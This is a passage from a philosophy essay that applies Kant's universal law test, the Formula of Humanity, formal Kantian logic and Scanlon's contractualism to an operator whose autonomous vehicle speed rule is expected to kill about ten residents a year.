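Almost any act can pass Kant's test of whether its maxim can be willed as a law if the person acting adds enough detail to the maxim. A man who robs a bank because he needs money seems to fail the test, because if everybody who needed money did this, there would soon be no money in banks to rob. But suppose he describes his maxim as robbing the branch on the corner of Mill Street at ten past three on the first Tuesday in May, in order to make money. Everyone in the world could adopt that maxim and the banking system would survive.

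A person doesn't acquire a maxim just by announcing it. A murderer who says "I am only defending myself" as he attacks a sleeping enemy hasn't acquired a maxim of self-defence. Allison makes a similar point about very specific maxims. Kant tells people to test the maxims they actually have, and nobody has maxims like the one about Mill Street.

That seems right about street names and dates, but people do think of their own wrongdoing as exceptional, and "just this once" is a very common excuse. In a passage that O'Neill discusses in *Universalism in ethics* (Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 1998), Kant says that when we break a duty we don't really will that our maxim become a law. We want the opposite to remain the law, and we make an exception for ourselves, perhaps only for this occasion. On his account, the restriction to oneself or to one occasion is not part of the principle. The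 person who lies "just this once" still relies on a general rule of honesty and wants to be excused from it.

O'Neill's account of maxims explains why these details are left out. She came to see a maxim as the principle that underlies a person's more specific intentions and guides them. In one of her examples, a host makes coffee for a new visitor. He intends many things, such as choosing a mug and adding milk, but they all serve the aim of making the visitor welcome. If he had run out of coffee, he would have found another way to do that. Similarly, if the Mill Street branch had been shut, the robber would have tried another one, and he would have been just as happy to do it on a Wednesday. The address and the date do not guide him, so they are not in his maxim.

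This answers the problem of narrow description fairly well without requiring maxims to be rules of life. The host's principle may last no longer than the visit. The answer works less well when a detail really does guide someone. A clerk who steals only from the employer who underpaid her, and only what he owes her, would not have stolen from anyone else. But her maxim is then to take back what people have cheated her of, which is still a general principle and an interesting one to test.

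Kant's test determines whether a finished maxim passes, but not which facts the maxim should include. Adding or omitting a fact can reverse the verdict, as in an example from the philosopher Jonathan Dancy that Sanwoolu (2025) uses in an article on Kant and AI. Causing someone pain is wrong. It isn't wrong if the pain is a legal punishment for an offence, but it is wrong after all if the person punished was unjustly convicted. Elizabeth Anscombe had earlier objected in much the same way that the test is useless without some rule about which descriptions of an act are relevant.

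Barbara Herman answers that people have already learned what she calls rules of moral salience before they apply the test. These rules pick out the features of a situation that call for moral attention, but they don't settle how much a feature weighs or what to do about it. Someone who has learned them sees that an act would injure or deceive a person, and knows that this belongs in any honest description of what she is doing. Herman thinks that the rules are themselves grounded in the moral law. Sanwoolu, following a recent critic, finds little support for this in Kant's writings and prefers to rely on practical judgment, which lets a person revise her first maxim when a new fact turns out to matter. In Sanwoolu's example, someone has promised to give Toby $5,000. The maxim of always keeping promises seems to apply until it comes out that the promiser acted under duress, and then he needs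 a maxim about promises made under duress.

Either answer would deal with Dancy's example, but both have the drawback that much of the moral thinking happens before the test begins. If danger to life has to go into a maxim because it matters morally, the agent must have noticed the victims before applying the test.

### Two maxims for the fleet

In the fleet case, the maxim belongs to the operator, who also develops the vehicles' software. Whether an AI system could have maxims of its own is disputed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reserves moral concepts for competent moral agents and leaves the duties with designers and users. Sanwoolu argues that an AI system could simulate acting on maxims without being a moral agent.

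Here are two candidates for what she is doing when she picks the fast rule.

- **The time-saving maxim:** When I set the speed of my vehicles on residential streets, I will choose the fast rule in order to shorten residents' journeys.
- **The known-deaths maxim:** When I set the speed of my vehicles on residential streets, I will choose the fast rule in order to shorten residents' journeys, although I know that it will kill about ten of them a year.

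The two maxims have the same circumstance, act and end. They differ only in the final clause, which has the same form as the one Kant gave his borrower. She knows about the deaths as surely as the borrower knows that he won't repay, but that alone doesn't show that the known-deaths maxim is hers.

But the two cases are not quite alike. We need the borrower's clause to describe a false promise, because the promise is false in that he knows he won't keep it. We could leave out the operator's clause and still be describing someone who sets a speed to save people time. The deaths are only a side effect, and she could defend the time-saving maxim by saying that she would have done the same if the fast rule killed nobody.

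We should also ask her what she would have done if the estimate had been 10,000 deaths a year, or one resident in a hundred. If she would still have chosen the fast rule, then she has no regard at all for the people in the road, and Kant's test surely ought to examine that. If she would have switched to the slow rule, then her choice depended on the number of deaths all along. Her maxim has an "unless" clause of the kind Rawls described. She will run the fleet fast unless too many people die, and she did not count ten deaths as too many. In either case, the time-saving maxim leaves out something that O'Neill's question reveals and that Herman's trained observer would have included from the start, so the known-deaths maxim is the more honest description.

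The scope of the maxim is harder to fix. Suppose again that the software makes the operator approve each trip separately. She might then claim that her maxim concerns only this trip and its one-in-a-million chance of killing someone. O'Neill's account supports a good reply, because the same principle guides her first approval and her millionth. She is applying a rule she has already settled on, and she knows roughly how many times she will apply it. The threshold views could not support this reply, since they gave no reason to count her approvals together.

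It doesn't help with the town where a million residents drive themselves. Each driver knows only that he has a very small chance of killing somebody, so he couldn't truthfully add the operator's last clause to his own maxim. About ten people still die, but no driver's maxim includes their deaths.

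## The universal law test applied to a rule expected to kill

If Kant's test ruled out either of the operator's two maxims, a Kantian could object to all ten deaths at once, without counting trips. The known-deaths maxim seems more likely to fail the test, since it at least refers to the victims.

### The procedure

Kant tells people to act only on a maxim that they can at the same time will as a universal law. Readers usually break this test into four steps.

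1. State the maxim, including the end that the act serves.
2. Imagine a world in which everyone acts on the maxim, as reliably as if it were a law of nature.
3. Check whether that world is conceivable, with oneself in it and acting on the maxim.
4. If it is, check whether one could will that world without contradicting oneself.

For Kant, a maxim that fails at the third step violates a strict duty, such as the duty not to make false promises. One that fails only at the fourth step violates a wider duty, such as the duty to help others, which leaves people some choice about when and how much to help.

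The borrower who makes a false promise fails at the third step. He imagines a world in which everybody short of money promises repayment without meaning it. Lenders there would laugh at such promises "as vain pretense", so a false promise could not get him the money. Kant's example for the fourth step is a comfortable man who decides never to help people in trouble. A world without help is conceivable, but the man may need help himself one day, and he would have willed that nobody give it.

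John Stuart Mill complained that Kant never finds a contradiction and only shows that nobody would choose the results of everyone's behaving badly. Korsgaard (1985), in *Kant's Formula of Universal Law*, replies that this would turn the test into rule utilitarianism, on which the right rules are those with the best results when people generally follow them. One could still call the bad results a contradiction by defining a rational person as someone opposed to them. But Kant was trying to prove roughly this connection between reason and morality, so he could not assume it in the definition. To condemn the fast rule by Kant's test, then, we must show more than that a world full of fast fleets would have bad results.

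### What counts as a contradiction

Korsgaard distinguishes three readings of the contradiction in conception test. On the logical reading, the act becomes inconceivable once everyone does it. If nobody accepted promises to repay, there would be no such promises, yet the borrower would be imagining a world where people still make them. Stapleford (2007), in *On the Contradiction in Conception Test of the Categorical Imperative*, defends this reading as more faithful to Kant's text than Korsgaard's own. The logical reading suits promising because promising is a practice that exists only while people mostly follow its rules.

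Killing doesn't depend on any practice. Korsgaard adapts an example from Paul Dietrichson, a maxim of killing children who cry at night more than average in order to get enough sleep. If all parents acted on this maxim, killing would still be possible. Dietrichson proposed to catch such maxims at the fourth step, but that would make the duty not to kill a child a wide duty, which it obviously isn't.

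On the teleological reading, instincts and kinds of action have natural purposes, and a maxim fails if its universal adoption would make one of them unfit for its purpose. Kant argues against suicide on the ground that self-love exists to keep us alive, so a system of nature in which it led people to end their lives would contradict itself. Korsgaard objects that the man in despair doesn't care whether his instinct for self-preservation works well, and could will a world without it.

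Korsgaard prefers a practical reading, on which a maxim fails if its universal adoption would defeat the agent's own purpose. This rules out some killings. Suppose a woman is second in line for a job and considers murdering the favourite. She wants to keep the job as well as get it, but if everybody got jobs this way, somebody would soon murder her for hers. Korsgaard admits that the argument doesn't rule out killing for revenge or out of hatred, because the killer wants nothing beyond the victim's death.

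Kleingeld (2017), in *Contradiction and Kant's Formula of Universal Law*, thinks that readers have neglected Kant's words "at the same time". On her account, a person must be able to will a maxim as her own and, at the same time, as a universal law. It is a contradiction to will that I eat chocolate while willing that nobody does. Similarly, the borrower wills that he get money by a false promise and also wills a world in which nobody can. The ordinary egoist wants help for himself and wills a world in which nobody gives any.

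These readings lead to different results for a hermit who will neither give help nor take it. Korsgaard suggests that every will has the purpose of being effective in pursuing its ends, so a world without help would frustrate the hermit's will whatever he says he wants. Kleingeld explains what is wrong with the egoist without assuming such a purpose, but she grants that her argument doesn't work against the hermit, though other arguments may. Timmermann (2018), in *A tale of two conflicts*, agrees with her about "at the same time" but insists that the agent is still part of the imagined world. If so, the operator must picture herself living among the vehicles as well as directing them.

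### The fast rule goes through

The time-saving maxim passes the third step on every reading. A world in which all operators choose the fast rule is conceivable, because the vehicles run just as they do now. Fast driving doesn't pervert any obvious natural purpose. The residents' journeys are still shorter, so the operator achieves her purpose, and she can will both that she choose the fast rule and that every other operator choose it.

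Kleingeld's account also explains why the deaths do not affect the result of the test. On her reading, Kant works out only what the universal law necessarily and immediately implies, given the content of the maxim, and does not predict its probable effects from experience. The fast rule's ten deaths a year depend on facts about streets, brakes and pedestrians, which the time-saving maxim does not mention.

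The known-deaths maxim does include the deaths in the imagined world, since every operator there knows that her speed is expected to cause them. But it passes as well. Kleingeld notes that Kant assumes people in the imagined world know the universal law. The borrower's plan then fails, because it needs a lender who believes him. The operator's plan doesn't depend on anyone being mistaken, since the vehicles would still get residents home sooner if they had all read the estimate of deaths in the newspaper.

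The operator's maxim also passes the fourth step. As a resident, she would run a 1 in 100,000 risk of death each year and save 6 hours. Many people freely accept worse bargains, and she can accept this one without giving up any purpose she must have as a rational being. Someone might extend Korsgaard's point about security by arguing that wanting free time includes wanting to be alive to enjoy it. But the murderer would have had rivals trying to kill her, whereas the operator would have a 99.999% chance each year of keeping both her life and her 6 hours.

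Small changes to the maxim make it fail the test. Suppose the operator publishes an estimate of zero deaths so that residents will keep using the fleet. If every operator did so, and everyone knew it, nobody would believe the figures, and the lie would fail for the same reason as the borrower's lie. Or suppose she exempts her own street because she wants the time saved but won't accept the danger from anybody's fleet. She can't will this as a universal law, because other operators would then exempt their own streets and not hers.

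Korsgaard remarks that Kant's view is best at handling the temptation to make an exception of oneself. An operator who publishes her estimate, lives in the town and walks to work there makes no exception of herself. She may still be wrong to choose the fast rule, but for a different reason. Even in ordinary cases, few philosophers now rely on the universal law formula to sort right actions from wrong ones. Bagnoli (2021), in *The Practical Significance of Kant's Categorical Imperative*, reports an "overwhelming consensus" that it fails as a procedure for doing so.

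### A hundred fleets

Widening the maxim is one way to repair the test. The operator isn't interested in vehicles for their own sake and would presumably make the same choice about any other service. Her maxim could therefore be "Whenever I can save each resident 6 hours a year by imposing on each a 1 in 100,000 yearly risk of death, I will do so." In the universal version, everybody who runs a service in the town acts on this maxim.

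Suppose there are 100 such services. Each resident has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being killed by one of them in a given year, and about a 7.7% chance over 80 years. Together the services kill about 1,000 of the town's residents a year. One might conclude that no rational person could will such a world.

However, the benefits have also grown a hundredfold. Each resident now saves 600 hours a year, or 25 full days, and the exchange is still 600,000 hours for each death, as it was with one fleet. Someone who thought that a good exchange has no new reason to refuse it, unless a yearly risk of 1 in 1,000 is more than a rational being can accept for any benefit. We also chose the figure of 100 services ourselves. The maxim doesn't specify a number, and with ten services the risk would be 1 in 10,000.

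If the mere chance of frustrating an essential purpose is enough for a contradiction, the operator's maxim fails, but so does the opposite maxim of never imposing any risk of death on others. A Kantian might argue against the operator's maxim by appealing to the duty to help others. The comfortable man can't will a world without help, because he might need some, so a small chance of disaster already seems to count at the fourth step. Likewise, the operator can't will a world in which she might be one of the thousand. But if everyone followed the opposite maxim, nobody could drive, put up a building or perform surgery, and people would be far less able to pursue their ends.

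Wilson, in *Moral Health, Moral Prosperity, & Universalization in Kant's Ethics*, proposes instead that a universal law must be consistent with both the integrity and the effective exercise of rational agency. This describes the operator's difficulty fairly well, since the deaths destroy rational agents and the slow rule takes from a million others time that they would use to pursue their ends. Choosing between the rules on this basis requires knowing how much of one loss outweighs how much of the other, and the idea of a contradiction doesn't help us compare those amounts.

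The wider maxim also hides unfairness. Concentrating the whole risk on certain streets seems worse than spreading it across the town. But if all 100 services concentrated their risk, each on a different hundredth of the town, every resident would face a 1 in 1,000 risk from one service and none from the other 99, which is the same total as before. An operator who imagines this world overlooks the complaint of the people on the dangerous streets, which is that in the actual town nobody else bears the risk.

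### People as ends

Kant's second formula, which commentators call the Formula of Humanity, requires us to treat humanity, in ourselves and in others, always as an end and never merely as a means. Korsgaard relies on it to prohibit killings that the universal law test misses, such as killing for revenge, and one might expect it to prohibit the fast rule too.

The ban on using people merely as a means is hard to apply here. The false promiser uses the lender, because he needs the lender's trust to get the money. The operator, like the tactical bomber, can kill people without using them, because she doesn't need her victims to achieve her end.

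The requirement to treat people as ends covers more. Kant says that the lender could not possibly agree to what the borrower is doing to him, since the borrower's plan depends on the lender not knowing about it. Residents could agree to the fast rule, because they know the estimate, and those who ride in the vehicles get something in return for the risk. Residents who never use the fleet have a less obvious reason to agree, though perhaps they benefit from other people's risky activities. They still could agree, so the fast rule satisfies the formula if it requires only possible agreement. If it requires agreement that is reasonable to give, we need an account of what is reasonable, and Kant's formula doesn't supply one.

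Kant also says that things have a price and can be replaced by something of equal value, while persons have a dignity and have no equivalent. This seems to condemn the operator outright, because her choice puts the value of a life below 600,000 hours of other people's time. But it also condemns almost everyone else, because no number of hours could then make up for even the tiniest risk of killing someone. A constraint against any chance of killing has the same problem.

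Bjorndahl, London and Zollman (2017), in *Kantian Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, observe that critics usually challenge Kantians with tragic cases, in which respect for one person conflicts with respect for another, and that Kantians have neglected the more ordinary problem of uncertainty. They propose a notion of morally insignificant risk, under which a person may accept some risk to dignity for a material benefit without treating people as things that have a price. Barrington lists this proposal among the threshold proposals.

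The idea is attractive, since nobody thinks that a woman who drives to the shops has put a price on the pedestrians. For the fleet, though, much depends on which difference in risk has to be insignificant. Suppose we can ignore any difference of less than 1 in 1 million in a resident's yearly risk, and the software has twenty equal steps between the slow rule and the fast one. Each step adds 1 in 2 million to the risk and saves each resident 18 minutes a year. Since the added risk is insignificant, the operator should prefer each setting to the slower one before it because it saves time, and twenty steps take her to the fast rule. But if she compares the fast rule directly with the slow one, the difference is 1 in 100,000, which is ten times too large to ignore, so she should prefer the slow rule, and her preferences are circular.

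She can escape the circle by comparing the total risk under each setting, instead of the difference between settings, and picking the fastest speed that keeps each resident's risk under 1 in 1 million. This is consistent, and it spares nine of the ten people. But with a million residents, it still leaves about one death a year on average and a 63% chance of at least one. As with thresholds, whether that is insignificant depends on whether we consider each resident or the whole town.

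Keating, a law professor at the University of Southern California who works on accident law, thinks arguments of this kind often assume, wrongly, that we must either forbid every trade-off that puts lives at risk or fall back on economic efficiency. In the case of the fast rule, someone could take a third position, that the operator must cut the danger well below the efficient level, until any further cut would make the service useless to the people it endangers. That would show a recognizably Kantian concern for the victims, but it would come from a view about what people owe one another when they impose risks, and neither of Kant's formulas contains that view.

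Kant discusses bad consequences elsewhere, but mostly to settle who is responsible for them. In his late essay on lying, a murderer asks where his intended victim is hiding. Kant held that somebody who lies is responsible for any harm the lie leads to, foreseen or not, while somebody who tells the truth, as duty strictly requires, is not responsible for the killing. This principle leaves open whether the operator is responsible for the ten deaths, because duty doesn't require her to choose the fast rule and, if the universal law test permits it, she violates no duty by choosing it.

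### Maxims in a formal logic

Several authors have tried to write Kant's formulas in a logic that a machine could use, so that an AI system could work out its duties without a built-in list. A formal version is useful here because its author must decide exactly what goes into a maxim. *Formalizing Kantian Ethics* (Olson, 2026) reviews the earlier attempts and adds a new one. Moshe Kroy partly formalized two of Kant's formulas in 1976, though Olson thinks the result is a version of the Golden Rule. Felix Lindner and Martin Bentzen formalized the Formula of Humanity in 2018, and Olson objects that their version rests on an informal notion of how an action affects people. Lavanya Singh formalized the universal law test in 2022, on the practical reading, and tested it with Isabelle, a program for checking proofs.

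Olson's logic, which he calls FULL, also follows the practical reading. A maxim has two parts, an action and a purpose:

For(action, purpose)

Olson universalizes a maxim by replacing the particular people and things in it with variables. "Karli will make a false promise to Jan to get money for travel" becomes the law that everyone who wills to have money for travel makes a false promise to somebody. Karli's maxim is permissible if, given the facts about her world, no contradiction follows from her willing both the maxim and the law.

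The contradictions come from a few rules about willing. Someone who wills a thing does not will its opposite. She also wills whatever follows from what she wills, given the facts. If she acts for a purpose, she takes it that her action helps bring it about. She must be alive to will anything.

Karli's case then runs like this.

1. She wills the law that everyone who wants travel money makes a false promise.
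2. Somebody else does want travel money, so in the world she wills there is at least one false promise to repay.
3. Olson includes as a fact that people believe such promises only if nobody breaks them. So Karli wills a world in which nobody believes them, and in which her own promise won't get her the money.
4. By acting on her maxim, she wills that her promise *will* get her the money. This is a contradiction, and the maxim is impermissible.

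Olson proves two more maxims impermissible. One is murdering a rival candidate to get and keep a job, which is Korsgaard's example. The other is never helping anyone in order to have more leisure. In the second case the contradiction is with staying alive, since nobody survives without help from others, and Olson uses the difference between the two contradictions to separate strict duties from wide ones. He counts the duty not to murder as strict, but notes that Barbara Herman derives it from the fourth step. He also argues, without a formal proof, that a surgeon's maxim of cutting into a willing patient to save her life would pass, because the method still works when all surgeons use it.

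In FULL the operator's two maxims are the same. Both are to run the fast rule in order to shorten journeys, and the form has no place for "although I know that it will kill about ten of them a year". Olson also leaves out circumstances, because people could tailor them to get the verdict they want. He concedes that describing the action properly probably still takes moral judgment. He says that Karli's murder might come out as permissible if we described it as destroying a collection of cells.

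The deaths nevertheless enter the test in another way. Suppose the facts include that some resident dies if the operator runs the fast rule for a year. She wills to run it, and she wills whatever follows from what she wills, so she wills that some resident die. Olson doesn't discuss side effects, but his rules don't allow a distinction between intending a death and foreseeing it, so the tactical bomber would will the civilian deaths just as the terror bomber does.

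The foreseen death of a resident does not change the verdict on the fast rule. A contradiction arises only if what the operator wills conflicts with her purpose or with her own survival, and the death of some resident conflicts with neither. The journeys are still shorter and she is still alive, so on these facts the maxim is permissible. Olson does not claim to have listed everything that a will requires, and somebody could add that it requires other people to stay alive. But that would make any rule under which someone dies impermissible, and it would add the kind of moral content that FULL is meant to do without.

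FULL also has no probabilities. A statement in it that an action causes something means that the action always does, and Olson notes that his logic can't yet represent a practice like promising, which continues despite the occasional broken promise. He hopes to add terms such as "few" and "most". For now, whoever writes down the facts must decide whether the fast rule kills. The answer depends on whether they consider one trip or a year of trips, because nearly every trip kills no one but in nearly every year some trip does. The verdict is the same either way, as long as the victim is somebody else.

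The operator is also a resident, however, and might be one of the ten. In the murder proof, Olson defends the assumption that somebody else wants Karli's job partly by arguing that Karli can never be certain that nobody does. If we likewise assume the operator's death because she can't rule it out, she wills a world in which she is dead, and the fast rule is impermissible. But she couldn't rule out her death on a single trip at walking pace either. Olson's reason is good enough for Karli, who can be fairly sure that her rival wants the job. Applied to a danger of 1 in 100,000, it would forbid any fleet rule that carried the slightest risk to the person choosing it.

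## Scanlon's contractualism: why principles come before acts

Residents could agree to the fast rule, and on one reading of Kant's second formula that is enough to permit it. It is harder to say whether a resident could reasonably reject the rule, and this is the question Scanlon built his theory around. According to his formula, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes from *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), an act is wrong if it would break principles for governing how people behave in general, provided that nobody could reasonably reject those principles. Scanlon has in mind informed people, under no pressure, who each want to find principles that the others could not reasonably reject.

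### The parts of the formula

For Scanlon, a principle is a claim about what counts, in a given kind of situation, as enough reason for a person to do a given kind of thing. He equates principles with Kant's maxims, but adds in a note that Kant was concerned with the maxims of particular actions, so a principle is more like a maxim already universalized. The operator's maxim applied only to her, but the corresponding principle is that anyone who sets the speed of vehicles on residential streets may treat shorter journeys as sufficient reason for a speed that kills about one resident in 100,000 each year.

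Many principles are only schemas. For instance, one may break a promise when that is the only way to help someone in serious need, but Scanlon doubts that anyone can state in advance how serious the need must be.

To test a principle, we consider how it would affect people if it were generally accepted. We usually don't know who these people are, so Scanlon uses standpoints, positions somebody might occupy under the principle, such as passenger or pedestrian. Generic reasons are those that anyone in a given standpoint would have. A pedestrian has reason to want not to be run over, whatever else she cares about. Zameska (2025), in *Why Contractualism Cannot Accept Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss*, stresses that standpoints only help us think about real people whom we can't identify, and that a standpoint we know to be empty gives nobody a reason to reject anything. The operator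 can't name anyone who will die, but she can be 99.995% sure that somebody will occupy the standpoint of a resident killed by one of her vehicles.

Scanlon's contractualism evaluates an act only through the principles that would allow or forbid it. The reasoning for one trip at the fast speed goes like this.

1. Find the principles that would allow the trip. Since principles are general, each of them would also allow every other trip of the same kind.
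2. For each principle, consider what life would be like in every standpoint if people generally accepted it.
3. Compare the objections to that principle with the objections to the alternatives.
4. If somebody could reasonably reject every principle that would allow the trip, the trip is wrong.

Nobody has to work out how dangerous this particular trip is. If a resident objects to the principle, the operator can't answer her by pointing out that the trip arrived safely, as almost all trips do.

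### One objection at a time

A person can't reasonably reject a principle because it is bad for her if every alternative would burden somebody else more. Scanlon says that "reasonable" here describes what somebody has sufficient reason to do, given the relevant considerations, which in this case include other people's reasons. He does not mean it as a moral word, because that would make the theory circular. A resident who objects to the fast rule has to say what it would do to her. If she could reject it on the ground that it is wrong to kill people, the test would depend on the answer it was supposed to give.

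Her objection can still be about more than her welfare. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a principle that assigns burdens by race. A person may reject it because it treats her race as a reason to burden her, even if assigning the burdens at random would burden someone else just as heavily. Similarly, residents of the known streets could object both to the danger and to the operator putting all of it on them for no good reason.

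Each person objects on her own behalf, and on Scanlon's original view we compare objections one against one. This rules out adding objections together across people. In his best-known example, Jones has had an accident in a television station and is receiving extremely painful electric shocks. Rescuing him requires turning off the power, which would make billions of viewers miss the last half hour of the World Cup final. No single viewer's objection is nearly as strong as Jones's, so the number of viewers makes no difference.

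In the fleet case, the operator can't appeal to the 6 million hours that the fast rule saves, because no single person would lose 6 million hours under the slow rule. A resident who rides ten times a year would lose 6 hours. The deaths can't be added together either, so nobody can object to all ten deaths at once. Contractualists disagree about whether a resident may object to losing her life or only to a 1 in 100,000 chance of losing it, and the verdict on the fast rule depends heavily on which is right.

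Scanlon has since given up the strict comparison of one person's reasons with another's. Suppose a rescuer can save either one stranger or a group of five, but not both. The single stranger's reason to want rescue is as strong as that of any one of the five, so the old view gave no clear ground for saving the larger group. Scanlon now thinks this was a mistake by contractualism's own standards, because principles must be justifiable in light of everybody's reasons. Borrowing an idea from Frances Kamm and Rahul Kumar, he argues that the single stranger must consider the reasons of all five. One of these counterbalances her own and the other four remain, so she can't reasonably reject a principle of saving the five.

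This argument lets numbers matter without adding five deaths into one larger loss. But it assumes that the reasons are of the same kind, and Scanlon says he has no general explanation of how several people's reasons can outweigh one person's. So it doesn't show that a million people's reasons to want 6 more hours a year could outweigh one person's reason to want to live.

In the contract theory Rawls developed after his article on rules, the parties choose principles of justice for a society from behind a "veil of ignorance". They don't know who they are, so self-interest leads each of them to consider everyone. In Scanlon's theory, by contrast, people know their own circumstances, and they care about others' objections because they want to be able to justify themselves. A resident of the dangerous streets can therefore object as someone who lives there, which she wouldn't know behind the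 veil.

### Reasons that no single act provides

Scanlon judges acts by principles because, in his view, people have reason to care both about how individual acts affect them and about how they would be affected if a principle were generally accepted.

Some of these effects accumulate within one life. Parfit pointed out that an act of pollution may shorten each person's life by less than a minute, which seems trivial until many people pollute. Similarly, one trip under the fast rule adds about 1 in 1 trillion to a given resident's chance of dying, but a year of the fleet's trips adds 1 in 100,000. Adding up these risks doesn't violate the ban on aggregation, because they all fall on the same person.

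The burdens on the person who acts also add up. Almost everybody agrees that a passer-by must rescue a child drowning in a shallow pond if the sacrifice is small. Scanlon imagines somebody who often walks past a pond where young children play unsupervised. The duty to rescue them could take over much of his life, even though each rescue would require only a small sacrifice. Scanlon thinks this gives people a reason to insist on a fence or a lifeguard, even if the man still has to rescue the children in the meantime.

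Other effects of a principle, such as the assurance it gives people, don't come from adding up acts. We don't want anybody to search our houses, and we also want to be confident that nobody will, which requires other people to regard our houses as off limits. Scanlon takes this idea of security from Mill. In the fleet case, parents might keep their children indoors because they know that vehicles go fast on every street. General acceptance of the fast rule would impose that burden even in a year when the vehicles happened to kill nobody.

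Scanlon's appeal to security also helps him answer an old objection to theories that justify rules by their results, which is that there seems to be no reason to keep a rule when breaking it would have a better result. On his view, a principle is more than a means of producing good acts. An exception that does more good than harm on one occasion can still be unjustified, because allowing exceptions of that kind would leave everybody less secure.

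He applies this to a case of Parfit's, in which Grey could give White an organ, losing a few years of life so that White could gain many more. If we compare only what each stands to lose, Grey must give up the organ. But a principle requiring such gifts would also require White to pass the organ on as soon as somebody else could gain more from it, and nobody could count on keeping their own organs. Scanlon thinks this makes it unreasonable to reject a principle that lets Grey keep his, though he allows that others may disagree.

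### Judging the act directly

Hanoch Sheinman, in *Act and Principle Contractualism* (2011), argued that contractualists should drop the principles. On act contractualism, an act must itself be justifiable to each person, and a person must act if someone else could reasonably reject her not acting. The view keeps the ban on aggregation, so it still requires rescuing Jones. Sheinman's complaint about principles resembles the charge that rule utilitarians worship rules. If what ultimately matters is that nobody can reasonably reject what we do, it seems perverse to follow a principle when somebody can reasonably reject our doing so.

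Some philosophers have replied that act contractualism doesn't make sense, since justifying something means giving reasons, and we express reasons best through general principles. Bourguignon (2024), in *On the possibility of act contractualism*, grants the connection between reasons and principles but argues that we can still state a view on which people accept or reject the act itself. She also argues that this view reaches different verdicts from Scanlon's and better fits the reasons for being a contractualist.

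Salomon has a more practical objection to act contractualism. Suppose he has a spare $20 and could see a film or feed a hungry person through a local charity. The hungry person's reason is much stronger than his, so under act contractualism he must give the money away, and the same will be true of the next $20. He thinks the film is permissible, because if he always had to give up his spare money he would lose control over his life. An act contractualist can't appeal to that, since no single donation would have this effect.

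The same omission can make an act contractualist too lenient. In another of Salomon's cases, he skips a coffee date to hear a philosophy talk. His friend had planned to work in that café anyway and isn't hurt, so has little reason to object to this one absence. But if Salomon did this repeatedly, the friend might come to feel worthless. Salomon thinks this possibility explains why even the single absence is wrong.

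Act contractualism also has difficulty with the fleet. If the act is one trip, a resident can object only to a 1 in 1 trillion chance of death, unless improbability doesn't weaken her objection at all. The passenger can reply that he would lose 36 minutes under the slow rule. An act contractualist could say that the relevant act is setting the speed, but then the verdict would change if the software made the operator approve each trip, just as it did for deontologists who set a threshold for risk.

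### One person's policy or a rule for everyone

Salomon's own proposal, maxim contractualism, lies between these views. We ask what would happen if this agent followed a maxim over time while everybody else went on behaving as they do now. He prefers this to Scanlon's view because a principle that is excellent if everybody accepts it can be disastrous to follow when few others do. The operator's approvals would all come under one maxim, so a resident could object to the whole year's risk.

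Salein's reply to Salomon, in the Journal of Ethics and Social Philosophy (2025), concerns harms that many people cause together. Salomon had conceded that one person's littering makes hardly any difference to a clean town, but argued that the litterer is unfair to the neighbours whose restraint he benefits from. Salein changes the example so that the wind carries all litter from some fortunate neighbourhoods into poorer ones. The litterers' own streets stay clean whether or not their neighbours litter, so they don't benefit from anybody's restraint. It still seems wrong of them to litter. One person's litter is too little to give the poorer residents a strong objection to his maxim, but they would have a strong objection to a principle allowing everybody to litter.

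Salein considers a broader idea of fairness, on which a person treats others unfairly if he does what he could not allow them to do, given what he cares about or ought to care about. He thinks this might explain the wrong, but that Salomon can't use it, because a maxim regulates only one person's conduct and so implies nothing about what others may do.

The town where residents drive themselves has the same structure as Salein's example. For each view, the table shows the risk of death that a resident could object to, assuming every trip is as dangerous as it is under the fast rule.

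| What must be justifiable to her | One operator runs every trip | A million residents drive themselves, ten trips each |
|---|---|---|
| One trip | 1 in 1 trillion | 1 in 1 trillion |
| One agent's maxim, over a year | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 billion |
| A principle for everyone, over a year | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 |

Without principles, then, residents would lose their objection to what many drivers together do to them. If there were no maxims either, they would also lose their objection to the operator whenever she divided her decision into small enough pieces. With principles, dividing the decision doesn't remove their objection, because a principle that allows one approval allows all of them.

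Testing principles leaves open some questions about what to count. For example, Scanlon's formula doesn't determine whether to test a principle for vehicle fleets or a wider one for all services that save time but cause some deaths.

Scanlon now also thinks he oversimplified cases like the town of drivers. When harm comes from many people's trivial contributions, he thinks each contribution is usually wrong because it violates an established norm that people need for protection. If there is no such norm, people must make some effort to establish one, as well as doing the right thing themselves. A resident who drives slowly while everybody else drives fast does very little for pedestrians, and she also owes them some support for a speed limit. Unlike this resident, the operator can remove the fleet's whole danger by herself.

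Zameska defends a role for single acts even within a theory of principles. Suppose someone must choose between two options. She can fire a six-chamber revolver, loaded with one bullet, at a person, or she can destroy an opaque box that has a one in six chance of containing a person. Zameska thinks she should destroy the box, because if it is empty, firing the gun would endanger a real person for the sake of nobody. A defender of principles might answer that tossing a coin every time would kill as many people in the long run as always choosing the box, so neither rule is easier to reject. Zameska replies that tossing a coin would sometimes lead her to fire the gun when the box was empty, and she couldn't justify that to the person in front of her. (Zameska says this would happen in about one case in six. It would be five in twelve, since the coin picks the gun half the time and the box is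 empty five times in six.)

A defender of principles can fairly object that this reply assumes single acts can be justified without principles, which is what the two sides disagree about. Zameska has a better argument, which avoids that assumption: people who certainly exist could reject the coin-tossing rule itself, because it makes them bear risks for the sake of people who may not exist. This argument matters less for the fleet, since the operator can be nearly certain that her rule will have victims.

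### Deaths that the operator only foresees

Kant's test could permit one operator's choice of speed and forbid another's choice of the same speed because their ends differ. Scanlon avoids this result by arguing, in *Moral Dimensions* (2008), that an agent's intention doesn't bear directly on whether her act is permissible. He rejects the doctrine of double effect for the same reason.

One of his arguments uses Judith Thomson's Loop case, a variation on the trolley problem. A runaway trolley will kill five people unless somebody switches it onto a side track, where it will kill one. Most people think switching it is permissible. In Loop, the side track rejoins the main line, so the trolley will still reach the five unless hitting the one person stops it. Somebody who switches the trolley in Loop needs it to hit him to save the five, and the doctrine forbids using a death in this way. But most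 people who consider the case still think switching it is permissible.

In Scanlon's other case, a dying patient in great pain wants a drug that will relieve the pain and also kill her. Her doctor might give it to relieve the pain, to end her life mercifully or to inherit her money. The last motive would show that he is a bad man, but Scanlon doesn't think it makes giving her the drug impermissible. Scanlon writes that an act is wrong because of "the consideration or considerations that count decisively against it", not because the agent gave them too little weight. Intentions still help us predict what people will do and affect whether we should blame them.

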